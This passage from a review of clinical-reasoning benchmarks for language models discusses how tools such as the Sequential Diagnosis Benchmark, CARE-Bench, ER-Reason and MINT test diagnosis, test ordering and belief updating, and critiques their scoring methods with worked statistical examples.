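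The models also had trouble interpreting the evidence. In 45% of the cases that a model got wrong after ordering its own tests, it was also wrong when it had the whole record. The best model, Qwen3.8-27B, was right about half the time. Each of the ten models badly misdiagnosed between 24 and 45% of dangerous conditions such as heart attacks and clots in the lung. These scores are much lower than those on the 19-disease test, but the task is also more open because Wu and colleagues did not filter patients by diagnosis. The 94 most common diagnoses cover half of the patients.

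### Simulated patients and gatekeepers

Searching a database works for a blood count but not for a question such as "Does the pain move anywhere?" Some benchmarks therefore use another language model to play the patient or to answer from the case file. AgentClinic is a well-known example. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a simulated clinic that tests models through dialogue and can include images as well as text. A simulated patient lets the tested model ask anything, but the patient's replies can affect the model's score. If the patient volunteers that it stopped taking its anticoagulant, the model gets credit for a fact it never asked for.

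The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark uses a gatekeeper to control what the tested model learns about a patient. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, introduces the benchmark, which uses 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The model, or a doctor, starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. The gatekeeper, OpenAI's o4-mini, has the full case file and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific request. It refuses vague requests such as "blood work", so the model must order a particular test, such as a "CBC" (complete blood count). The gatekeeper also doesn't interpret results.

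Every workup also has a price, since a model could otherwise order every test it could think of without penalty. A series of questions counts as one visit to a doctor and costs $300. Ordering a test ends the visit, so a model that asks, tests and then asks again is charged for two visits. A language model translates each test into a standard billing code, which is priced from a large American health system's 2023 list. Nori and colleagues also use money as a rough stand-in for delay, discomfort and risk.

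| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, lower-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, highest-accuracy setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO is Microsoft's own system, here running on o3. One model plays five doctors, who keep a list of likely diseases, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, object to poor-value tests and check the work. Accuracy alone is misleading. The cost column shows that o3 by itself spends more than three times as much as the cheaper version of MAI-DxO, though the two are almost equally accurate.

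The physicians practised in the United States and Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Their 20% accuracy doesn't represent ordinary practice, because the journal publishes these cases for their difficulty and a generalist would refer many such patients to a specialist. The comparison supports only the claim that the models outperform generalists on rare and puzzling cases within this game. Every patient also has a disease notable enough to publish, so the benchmark doesn't measure how many needless tests a model would order for someone with a pulled muscle.

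EDBench-CP tests a more ordinary problem, chest pain, but its comparison with physicians is weaker. Four emergency doctors in China diagnosed 307 of the cases, averaging 2.70 out of 5 at a cost of $613 per case. Qwen3.8-27B scored 3.41 at a typical cost of $105. The doctors worked from machine-translated American records in an unfamiliar program, and Wu and colleagues discarded submissions that took under 30 seconds or included no tests. They attribute the doctors' high costs partly to a habit of defensive testing in China. Four doctors working in these conditions are too few to show that the model diagnoses better.

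### Tests that nobody ordered

A hospital record contains results only for tests that somebody ordered. Suppose a patient's doctors sent her straight for a CT angiogram, but a model sensibly requests an abdominal ultrasound first. The record has no ultrasound result, and nobody can go back and scan her. This problem affects all interactive benchmarks built on real records, and it gets worse as a model's choices differ more from the doctors', even when those choices are reasonable.

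Tests missing from a patient's record are also informative, because doctors choose tests according to what they suspect. A missing angiogram, for example, suggests that they weren't worried about a clot. A benchmark needs some way to handle a model's request for a missing test, and each of the three usual methods distorts the score differently.

The simplest way to handle a request for a missing result is to tell the model that it is unavailable. MIMIC-CDM does this and invites the model to try something else. Hager and colleagues argue that the record must contain everything needed for the diagnosis, since the doctors reached one, and that real hospitals sometimes lack a scanner too. The first argument holds only for a model that reasons as the doctors did, because another route to the same diagnosis may depend on a test they didn't need. Wu and colleagues add that the decisive evidence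 is sometimes outside the record, for instance in another hospital's files.

Refusals can lower or raise a score. They penalise a model whose plan is reasonable but differs from the doctors', and EDBench-CP adds to the penalty by counting the missing test against the model. But refusals also reveal which ideas the doctors didn't pursue, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Some models handle refusals poorly. In cases where the medical model Hulu-Med used up its 20 steps, two thirds of those steps were repeat orders for a test it had already been told was unavailable, most often a CT angiogram.

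Nori and colleagues also began by having the gatekeeper reply "Not Available" to requests for details missing from the published case. Doctors and models both made many such requests in pilot runs, and the reply showed them that they were off the expected path. The gatekeeper now generates a plausible result that fits the rest of the case, without disclosing that it is invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, real and invented, flagged eight as possibly problematic and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

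This review could establish that the invented results were plausible but not that they were true. A gatekeeper that knows the diagnosis may also make tests more reliable than they are. Suppose that a patient has a 30% chance of a disease, and that a test detects 80% of cases and never gives a false alarm. After a negative result, the chance of disease is still

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

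If the gatekeeper always invents a result that matches the true diagnosis, a negative result rules out the disease. A model that then dropped the disease would always be right in the benchmark, but on a ward it would be wrong for about one in 13 such patients. Nori and colleagues don't report how often the gatekeeper invents matching results, though instructions to it could make this less frequent.

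The third remedy is to restrict the choices, so that models seldom ask for something missing. Schwethelm and colleagues offer a fixed set of examinations and tests, use only diseases that those tests can diagnose, and select patients whose records contain enough evidence. Hager and colleagues likewise required an examination, blood tests and an abdominal scan. However, these restrictions favour patients with a thorough and conventional workup. EDBench-CP required an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, during the emergency visit, which excluded 1,765 people, including 160 with heart attacks and 43 with clots in the lung. The excluded patients were about as likely as those included to need intensive care, so the rule didn't simply remove mild cases.

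A menu can also give hints. If it lists only the tests that this particular patient had, an angiogram on the menu suggests a clot before the model has asked for anything. Using the same menu for every patient avoids the hint, but the model can then again request tests that have no recorded results.

None of these remedies is clearly best. Invented results suit a benchmark meant to allow unusual plans, while refusals keep every reported finding real. Wu and colleagues mark each request for a missing test, so readers can separate out the cases in which the model requested only recorded tests. Running the same models on the same patients under two of the remedies would show how much the choice affects their ranking.

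The gaps also make it hard to judge a model's choice of tests. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) compares four systems on 546 cases by the share of each patient's recorded tests that they requested. Overall, the systems requested 36 to 50% of the recorded blood tests. One of them, Decision2Care, requested 80% for pneumonia but only 17% for appendicitis. The record shows only what the doctors ordered, which may differ from what the patient needed, so a low share could mean that a system missed something important or that it avoided routine tests that would have changed nothing.

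### Knowing when to ask and when to stop

Members of the public often describe a symptom in a single sentence, and the safest reply may be a question. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tests whether models recognise this, using 500 cases based on medical conversations and patients' messages. Each case is revealed in one to three steps, and at each step the model should either ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a routine appointment or send the person for urgent care. The steps are fixed, so the benchmark measures whether a model would ask but not whether its question would get a useful answer.

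Asking for information was the right action at 74 of the 269 steps used for testing. Averaged over 11 models, only 19.0% of the replies at these steps kept to asking. A short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action raised this to 33.5%. The most common mistake was to recommend a routine appointment, which happened in 42% of the replies with the instruction. Models did better once the patient had disclosed everything. On the public half of the test cases, their accuracy with the instruction was 73.9% at the final step and 58.4% over all steps.

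The 33.5% figure depends on how CARE-Bench classifies replies that mix advice with questions. When a user asked about dizziness, ChatGPT told them to sit down, listed reasons to call an ambulance, and only then asked four questions. CARE-Bench uses GPT-5.5 to assign each reply a single action. One human reviewer agreed with 95% of a sample of these classifications, and a second agreed with 85%. The second reviewer disagreed especially about replies that opened with a question or had been cut off. Some replies counted as failures may therefore have contained the right question. But a dizzy person might well follow the first instruction without reading the questions at the end.

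Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested whether models use the answers they receive. Six models assigned an acuity level from 1 to 5, first from 425 complete emergency records and then from simulated nurse-patient conversations based on those records. In the conversations, the models gave a level after the first four turns, which cover the main complaint, and at four later points.

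Srirag and colleagues measured agreement with the recorded level using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, and penalises large errors much more than small ones. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 on the complete records. They scored lower at every point in the conversations, and giving them more of the conversation did not clearly improve their scores. Neither turning on extended reasoning nor two other prompting methods solved the problem.

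Srirag and colleagues removed or moved parts of the conversation to find out which turns mattered. Deleting the opening complaint changed the agreement scores throughout, but deleting later turns made almost no difference. They call this anchoring, the tendency to stick to one's first impression. However, when they moved the complaint to the end, the scores returned to normal as soon as the models had read it. This complicates their description, because the models seem to rely on what the complaint says wherever it appears and to make too little use of everything else.

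When asked, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 found more warning signs in the conversations of sicker patients, so they had not overlooked the other evidence. But the probability that the four open models assigned to the correct level fell as the conversation went on, typically by a factor of two to six.

In another experiment, the models could wait for more of the conversation before choosing a level. Most chose after a quarter or half of the remaining turns, while three emergency clinicians usually waited longer. On 50 conversations, the clinicians' agreement with the recorded levels was between 0.89 and 0.94, and the best model's was 0.30. The clinicians' scores show that the conversations contained enough information, so a lack of information doesn't explain the models' low scores. The gap would probably be smaller in a department with few extreme cases, because the models tend to choose level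 2 or 3 and this set has roughly as many patients at the extreme levels as in the middle.

Other work finds that models settle on an answer too soon. Zhu and colleagues cite MINT, a benchmark that releases the evidence over several turns. Models tended to commit early and were substantially more accurate when asked for the diagnosis later. In EDBench-CP, models that missed a heart attack had typically looked at about one measurement of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, when three were available. The level can be normal at first and rise over the following hours. MIMIC-CDM stores only the first result of each laboratory test (Hager, Jungmann and Rueckert, 2024, *MIMIC-IV-Ext Clinical Decision Making*), so it can't test for this mistake.

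## Measuring how a model revises its diagnosis

When a patient's troponin rises between two blood tests, her doctor should think a heart attack more likely than before. A benchmark that scores only the final diagnosis can't show whether a model raised its estimate of a heart attack after the second test, and by a sensible amount, or had settled on that diagnosis from the start. Some benchmarks therefore score each revision separately.

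Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted described diagnosis as a series of such revisions in a 1959 article in *Science*, "Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis". In their account, a doctor holds a probability for each possible disease and changes it whenever a finding arrives. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after = odds before × (share of patients with the disease who have the finding / share of patients without the disease who have it)

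In an example with invented numbers, one in ten patients like the woman with abdominal pain has a blocked bowel artery, so her starting odds are 1 to 9. If 80% of patients with a blockage and 20% of those without one have a raised lactate, her raised lactate multiplies the odds by 4. They become 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. If a lapsed anticoagulant is three times as common among patients with a blockage, learning about hers raises the odds to 12 to 9, or 57%. If a clear CT angiogram is a twentieth as common with a blockage as without one, that result would then lower the probability to 6%.

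Each result is the starting point for the next revision, and the order of the findings doesn't affect the final figure. A finding that is equally common with and without the disease, such as an old knee replacement, shouldn't change the figure. Multiplying in this way assumes that the findings are related only through the disease, which is often untrue, and doctors seldom know the exact frequencies. Tests of this skill therefore require a rough judgement instead of a calculation.

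### Script concordance tests

A script concordance test presents a short case and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a new finding. The candidate rates how much the finding raises or lowers the likelihood of the diagnosis, usually on a five-point scale from −2 to +2. A "script" is the mental picture of a disease that a doctor builds from experience.

Experts often disagree on these questions, so the usual scoring method gives partial credit. Suppose ten specialists judge how the woman's old gallstones affect the likelihood of a blocked artery. Six answer 0, three answer −1 and one answers −2. An answer of 0 then earns the full point, −1 earns half a point (3/6), −2 earns a sixth of a point, and any positive answer earns nothing.

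Liam McCoy and colleagues used this format to test language models in a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, they assembled 750 questions from ten datasets, nine of them previously unreleased, and compared ten models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%. GPT-4o scored 63.9%, o1-preview 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The models matched or beat the students on several tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

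These percentages aren't directly comparable to a 96% score on MedQA, which is the share of questions answered correctly. A script concordance score includes partial credit, and even a specialist loses marks for disagreeing with most of the panel. Comparing the models with doctors is more informative because both answered the same kind of question and were scored the same way.

The models chose the extreme answers too often. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that they also treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time. The overuse of extreme answers could explain part of the shortfall, since a model that answers +2 where most of the panel chose +1 loses credit despite getting the direction right. This error still matters clinically, because the strength of a suspicion can decide whether a doctor orders a scan.

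PcMED Project suggests that training a model to reason step by step may make it less flexible when a case is uncertain. The evidence is mixed. In the preprint of *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 58.5%, below GPT-4o's 63.6%, but o3, another reasoning model, came first in the published version.

### ER-Reason's data and decisions

ER-Reason applies the same format to real emergency visits. It contains 25,174 anonymised notes from 3,437 patients, who made 3,984 visits to the emergency department of a large academic hospital between March 2022 and March 2024. They arrived with 395 different complaints, most often abdominal pain, shortness of breath or chest pain. The first version, from 2025, included 72 explanations written by physicians and scored models by the medical terms their answers shared with these explanations. The May 2026 version has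 three decision tasks and 194 stepwise cases.

| Task | What the model receives | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Acuity | Age, sex, race, complaint and vital signs | One of five levels |
| Final diagnosis | Age, sex, complaint, the last discharge summary and the emergency doctor's note, with the diagnosis blanked out | A diagnosis with its ICD-10 code |
| Disposition | Age, sex, complaint, the recorded diagnosis and the doctor's note | One of nine outcomes, such as admission or discharge |
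| Stepwise case | A one-line summary, a fixed list of up to five diagnoses, and one finding at a time | A rating from −2 to +2 for each finding and a new ranking of the list |

When a model predicts the final diagnosis and the disposition, it sees the doctor's note only up to the section on the patient's course and disposition. This text still helps the model a lot because, as Mehandru and colleagues point out, emergency doctors often write down which diagnoses they considered and which they ruled out, and removing the exact name of the diagnosis may leave synonyms and abbreviations in place.

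Mehandru and colleagues tested eight models. The last column below, calculated from the hospital's decisions, shows what a model would score by giving every patient the same answer.

| Decision | Best model | Accuracy | Same answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acuity | GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 55% (level 3) |
| Final diagnosis, exact code | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 39.9% | not available |
| Disposition | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 71.5% | 58% (admit) |

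The best models therefore beat a constant answer by only 8 points on acuity and 14 points on disposition. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, scored 43.1% on acuity, well below the constant answer, and 57.5% on disposition, about the same as the constant answer.

Requiring an exact diagnosis code is strict, because neighbouring codes can describe nearly the same illness. Mehandru and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if it fell into the right disease group in CCSR, which groups ICD codes into broader categories. This raised the best score only to 45.1%, so most of the wrong codes were outside the right disease group too. Some may still have been defensible, because emergency doctors sometimes record a symptom, such as abdominal pain, when they haven't found the cause. A model that names a likely cause then gets no credit.

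The models did somewhat better when they first stated the general principles for a decision and then applied them. With this method, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 44.2% on exact codes and 49.2% on disease groups, but its score on disposition fell slightly.

### Scoring the ratings and the rankings

The 194 stepwise cases contain 787 findings, each paired with one diagnosis on the list. Suppose the woman's list is mesenteric ischaemia, pancreatitis, gastroenteritis and gallstones. At one step the model receives the finding that her lactate is raised, rates how this affects the likelihood of mesenteric ischaemia, and reranks all four diagnoses. At the next step it receives a finding about pancreatitis, together with its previous ranking. ER-Reason compares the model's ratings and rankings with those of emergency physicians. The physicians gave identical ratings only about half the time.

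Mehandru and colleagues measure agreement on the ratings with weighted kappa, as Srirag and colleagues did for acuity levels. With the common choice of squared distances, the formula is

κ = 1 − (mean squared difference between paired ratings) / (mean squared difference if the ratings were paired at random)

Take five invented findings.

| Finding | Physicians | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
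| 1 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| 3 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| 5 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Model A differs from the physicians by one point on three of the five findings, so its mean squared difference is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1)/5 = 0.6. Pairing each of the physicians' ratings with each of the model's (25 pairs) gives 4.2, the mean squared difference expected from random pairing. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.6/4.2 = 0.86. Model B gives the same answers as Model A except on finding 4, where it differs from the physicians by three points. Because the differences are squared, this error adds three times as much to the total as the three one-point errors combined. Model B's mean squared difference is 12/5 = 2.4 and random pairing would give 4.8, so its kappa is 0.5.

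For the rankings, ER-Reason uses Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties and *d* is the difference between a diagnosis's two positions in a list of *n*, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

If a model swaps the first two of four diagnoses, the squared differences in rank sum to 2 and the model scores 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. It would also score 0.8 for swapping the last two, although a doctor would care much more about a mistake at the top of the list.

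### What physicians' rationales add

Mehandru and colleagues tested the models on the stepwise cases without help, with the physician's one-sentence rationale for the current finding, and with the rationales for all the findings up to that point. To test the models' medical knowledge, they also gave them all the findings at once and asked only for the most likely diagnosis.

| Model | κ, no help | κ, current rationale | Right diagnosis, all findings at once | Right diagnosis, in steps | Right diagnosis, in steps with all rationales |
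|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.676 | 0.796 | 61.9% | 70.1% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.677 | 0.795 | 61.3% | 69.6% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.657 | 0.762 | 53.6% | 68.0% | 79.9% |
| o4-mini | 0.691 | 0.809 | 58.8% | 65.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Thinking | 0.652 | 0.756 | 62.4% | 64.2% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.662 | 0.771 | 61.3% | 63.4% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.672 | 0.795 | 56.2% | 62.4% | 81.4% |
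| Phi-4 | 0.538 | 0.719 | 53.1% | 49.5% | 77.3% |

Rationales helped every model. Agreement on the rankings also improved, from 0.53–0.65 without rationales to 0.74–0.81 with all of them. Mehandru and colleagues conclude that the models may have the medical knowledge but struggle to organise it and to update their beliefs as findings arrive.

The rationales may help for a simpler reason, which is that a model could copy the physician's conclusion without following the argument. According to one of the paper's examples, a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, doesn't classically cause a tender abdomen, "making it the least likely diagnosis". This sentence indicates both that the rating should be negative and where the diagnosis belongs in the ranking. Mehandru and colleagues acknowledge that rationales may partly work by drawing attention to the right diagnosis.

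The scores are consistent with the models using the rationales as hints. A rating depends on one finding, and adding the rationales for earlier findings to the current one slightly lowered kappa for all eight models. The earlier rationales did improve all eight models' rankings, which depend on all the diagnoses. Phi-4, the weakest model, gained the most on the ratings, and its score on the final diagnosis rose from 49.5% to 77.3% with rationales, which is higher than GPT-5.2 Thinking's score without them.

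A model that really used the physicians' arguments would produce some of the same results. Researchers could separate the explanations by deleting the concluding clause from each rationale, or by giving the model only the physician's rating. If the rating alone helped as much as the full rationale, the reasoning would have contributed little.

### Findings in steps or all at once

Seven of the eight models in the table did better when they received the findings in steps than when they received them all at once. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 14 points and both versions of GPT-5.2 gained 8, while only Phi-4 did worse. If updating step by step were the main obstacle, models should have done better with all the findings at once. Each estimate is uncertain by about 7 points in either direction, so the smaller gains could be due to chance, but there is no sign that steps made the task harder for most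 models.

The two versions also gave the model different instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sequence. In the all-at-once version, the model could reply only with the name of a diagnosis. In the stepwise version, it rated each finding, wrote a reason and ranked the whole list before giving a diagnosis, so it could reason in writing. That could explain the gain for GPT-5.2, but less easily the equal gain for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which reasons before it replies in both versions. A fairer comparison would present all the findings at once and still ask for the ratings, reasons and ranking.

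Mehandru and colleagues also report that accuracy falls as findings accumulate, and they suggest that early ranking errors carry over to later steps. GPT-5.2 put the right diagnosis first in 73% of cases after one finding and 69% after five. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 71% to 55%. But while all 194 cases have a second finding, only 128 have a fourth and 78 a fifth. The later figures therefore come from the cases with the most diagnoses to choose from, which are probably harder. Gemini's final diagnosis was right in 68% of all cases, so it must have done considerably better on cases with fewer findings.

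The first three steps cover almost the same cases, so comparing them is fairer. Over these steps, accuracy fell by 0 to 14 points, and by 3 points for each version of GPT-5.2. A small decline remains, most clearly in the weaker models. Early errors could cause it, as Mehandru and colleagues think, or each new finding could shift the model toward a different diagnosis on the list.

In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test of whether receiving information in sequence is the problem. Their benchmark, MINT, divides 1,035 written cases, most of them from exam question sets, into pieces that the model receives one at a time. They checked that the division lost almost no information by putting the pieces back together and asking the question again. The model either receives the question and its answer options at the start and may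 answer at any point, or receives the question last.

On the 600 MedQA cases, GPT-5-mini scored 95.5% when given the whole case at once and 95.0% when given the case in pieces with the question last. When the question came first, only 76.5% of its initial answers were right, but it corrected most of the mistakes and finished at 94.8%. Across the 11 models, more than half of the answers came within the first two turns, and laboratory results were especially likely to trigger a premature answer. So a strong model can combine findings that arrive in sequence, and it loses accuracy mainly by answering too soon. Weaker models don't recover as well. Med42-v2-70B, a medical model, scored 86.3% on whole cases but finished at 68.3% when the question came first.

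MINT's exam cases supply every finding regardless of what the model does, whereas *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) followed models that had to obtain the findings themselves. In 181 cases, a wrong diagnosis stayed wrong at the next step 90.8% of the time. This seems to contradict MINT's evidence of self-correction, but in nearly half of those steps the model learned nothing new, for instance because it repeated a request, and it never corrected its diagnosis in such a step. When it did learn a new fact, it corrected the diagnosis in 58 of 330 steps, or about 18%. The models therefore kept wrong diagnoses partly because they failed to find information that would change the diagnosis.

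In a related experiment, *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) took cases in which a model had submitted a wrong diagnosis before it had enough evidence, and then showed it the rest. In 49 to 78% of these cases, depending on the model, the model then gave the correct diagnosis the highest probability of ten candidates. ER-Reason can't detect errors caused by stopping too early, because its stepwise cases always continue to the last finding.

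### Reasoning models and 29 staged vignettes

In ER-Reason, extended reasoning did not detectably improve how well a model revised its diagnosis. GPT-5.2 Thinking did not differ significantly from GPT-5.2 on either the ratings or the rankings, and Claude 4.5 Thinking ranked diagnoses significantly worse than the ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparisons are useful because each pair shares the same underlying model, but they cover only one setting for the amount of reasoning. GPT-5.2 Thinking did outperform GPT-5.2 by 7 points on disposition.

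Claude 4.5 Thinking also rated findings as changing the likelihood of a diagnosis more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, with 737 non-zero ratings in the consistency analysis compared with 418. When Claude 4.5 Thinking rated a finding as making a diagnosis more or less likely, its ranking of that diagnosis moved in the same direction 87% of the time, the lowest rate of any model. GPT-5.2's rankings always moved in the same direction as its ratings. But consistent ratings can still be wrong, and GPT-5.2's kappa was only slightly higher than Claude 4.5 Thinking's.

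Mehandru and colleagues contrast their result with the Mass General Brigham study of 21 models, in which reasoning models did better. That study, *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), used the 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each vignette proceeds from the differential diagnosis through testing and the final diagnosis to management, and the model must select every correct option for each question. Its earlier answers stayed in its context. Rao and colleagues ran each vignette three times and collected 16,254 responses.

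The 11 reasoning models averaged 0.76 on the study's overall score, and the other ten averaged 0.67. This gap is weak evidence about the value of extended reasoning, because Rao and colleagues left the reasoning setting off wherever a model had one. The reasoning group also includes newer models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, while the other group includes Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Opus, and newer models could be better for many reasons. The two studies therefore conflict less than Mehandru and colleagues suppose, and ER-Reason's paired comparison is the better evidence.

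The overall score, called PrIME-LLM, rewards a model for doing well at every stage. Rao and colleagues plot the accuracy for five types of question on the axes of a radar chart and divide the area of the resulting pentagon by the largest possible area. This works out as

(*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5

where each *a* is the accuracy on one axis. A model with the same accuracy on all five simply has its accuracy squared. Rao and colleagues say that the score separates models better than overall accuracy, which ranged only from 0.81 to 0.90, whereas PrIME-LLM ranged from 0.64 to 0.78. But squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81, a range about as wide. The two measures also rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, so PrIME-LLM adds little information about which model is better.

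Failure rates were over 80% on differential diagnosis but, according to HealthDay (2026), below 40% on the final diagnosis. Rao and colleagues interpret this gap as evidence that models settle on one answer too early instead of keeping several possibilities open. However, the all-or-nothing scoring could produce much of the gap even if models didn't do this. If a question has ten options and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole question right only 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, of the time, which is a failure rate of about 80%.

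Under more lenient scoring, the models still did worse on differential diagnosis, which came out about 21 points below final diagnosis in a regression on question-level accuracy. ChatGPT also did worst on the initial differential in the same group's 2023 study, *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) found a similar gap of 23 points, averaged over 32 models, but warns that differential diagnosis is also the hardest part to score reliably, because experts agree less about which alternatives belong on the list. To show that models rule out possibilities too soon, Rao and colleagues would need to report how often the models left out a correct option and how often they added a wrong one.

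### Whether an early mistake affects later decisions

ER-Reason's decision tasks follow the order of an emergency visit, but the model's answer to one task isn't carried into the next. The disposition task includes the hospital's recorded diagnosis, so a model that mistook the woman's blocked artery for gastroenteritis would be given the correct diagnosis before deciding where to send her. It might well admit her, even though the same mistake in a real department could have sent her home.

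Mehandru and colleagues also report a score meant to connect the stages. They divided 3,285 visits into two groups. The high-acuity group has 2,258 visits by patients at levels 1 to 3, all of whom the hospital admitted. The low-acuity group has 1,027 visits by patients at levels 3 to 5, all of whom went home. GPT-5.2 scored 87.4% on the high-acuity visits and 37.0% on the low-acuity visits.

The paper doesn't make clear what these percentages count. According to the caption of the results table, they count visits where the model got both the disposition and the diagnosis right. According to the main text, they count visits where it got both the acuity level and the disposition right. The column headings seem to refer to inpatient and outpatient disease groups. The caption can't be correct if it uses the diagnosis scores from the rest of the paper, because GPT-5.2's percentages correspond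 to about 2,350 visits with both answers right, but it chose the right disease group in only about 1,720 of the 3,984 visits (43%).

All three descriptions include the disposition, so admitting everyone would inflate a model's high-acuity score. The model would get the disposition right for every patient in that group and for nobody in the other. Phi-4 scored 72.0% and 8.9% on the two groups, which looks much like that strategy. Mehandru and colleagues see a tendency to overtriage, meaning to treat patients as sicker than they are, and this fits the low scores for patients who went home. They suggest that models are better suited to ruling out the worst conditions first. But the high scores don't show good judgement about sick patients, because the analysis left out the 434 patients at levels 1 and 2 whom the hospital discharged, and a model that always admits would have been wrong about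 them.

The stepwise cases come closer to testing whether errors carry over from one step to the next, because the model receives its previous ranking at each step. Replacing that ranking with the physicians' ranking at some steps would show how much an early mistake affects later rankings, but Mehandru and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) asked models to use intensive-care records to estimate, at several points in a patient's stay, the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. At each point after the first, the model made one estimate from the patient's current condition alone and another after also seeing its previous estimate. For Qwen3-8B, the main model in the study, seeing the previous estimate increased the error in 46% of cases and reduced it in 30%.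 Average error rose in all eight models tested, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points.

Zeng and Zhang then kept the patient's condition fixed and supplied an invented previous estimate. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points on average. Some influence is reasonable, because in Ledley and Lusted's account every revision starts from an earlier probability, and a doctor would also take a colleague's previous assessment seriously. But it does harm when the earlier assessment is wrong. The average error was 0.33 when the invented estimate pointed towards the true outcome and 0.59 when it pointed away.

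The model also responded more strongly to signs of deterioration than to signs of improvement. Signs that breathing had become much worse raised its risk estimate by 45 points, while a matching improvement lowered it by only 26. Part of this difference arises because a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall, but a difference remained after Zeng and Zhang adjusted for this. The estimate could therefore stay high for too long after a patient recovers.

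Unlike the models in McCoy's study, Qwen3-8B usually kept its estimate when given uninformative details. When the added text repeated information it already had, the estimate stayed the same 97% of the time. A script concordance test can instead add a new fact that sounds medically important but has no bearing on the diagnosis, and that may be harder to ignore than repetition.

Qwen3-8B was a poor predictor even without its earlier estimates. Given one patient who would need a ventilator and one who wouldn't, it assigned the higher risk to the right patient about 54.5% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. A model that assesses the patient's current state more accurately might depend less on an earlier estimate. All eight models were open, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and within that range the larger versions were not consistently less affected.

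## Carrying out clinical tasks in a working record system

After making the right diagnosis, a doctor still has to prescribe drugs, order scans and write notes. In most of the tests described so far, a model only names these actions, and a program or another model compares its answer with a reference answer. Some newer benchmarks give the model a copy of a hospital record system, where it must find the patient's data and enter the orders itself. Researchers call a model that works this way an agent. It requests an action from a software tool, reads the result and chooses its next action, repeating these steps until it ends the task.

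Several of these benchmarks use FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that lets hospital software exchange records. Every entry in a FHIR record has a type, such as Observation for a test result, MedicationRequest for a prescription or ServiceRequest for a scan or referral. An agent sends one kind of request to search for entries and another to create them. Epic and other large record-system suppliers support the standard, so an agent that works on a test server could in principle work in a hospital.

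### Single orders and whole consultations

*MedAgentBench* (2025) was, as far as its creators know, the first benchmark in which a model works in a medical record system on its own. It has 300 tasks in ten categories and a FHIR server with the records of 100 patients. In one kind of task, the agent has to calculate and order a dose of potassium. According to *Medmarks*, the agent has eight rounds to finish a task. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* reports that the best model in the first tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 70% of the tasks.

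A second version of MedAgentBench added a calculator and a memory that stores a new instruction after each failure. All 300 tasks come from ten templates, so an instruction stored after one failure may help with other tasks from the same template. Scores with the memory are therefore not comparable to scores without it.

Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) criticise MedAgentBench because most of its tasks are a single step, such as finding one laboratory value or placing one order. Their benchmark, PhysicianBench, came out in May 2026 and has 100 tasks that take 27 tool calls on average. The cases are electronic consultations at Stanford across 21 specialties, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a written question, and the specialist studies the record and writes back.

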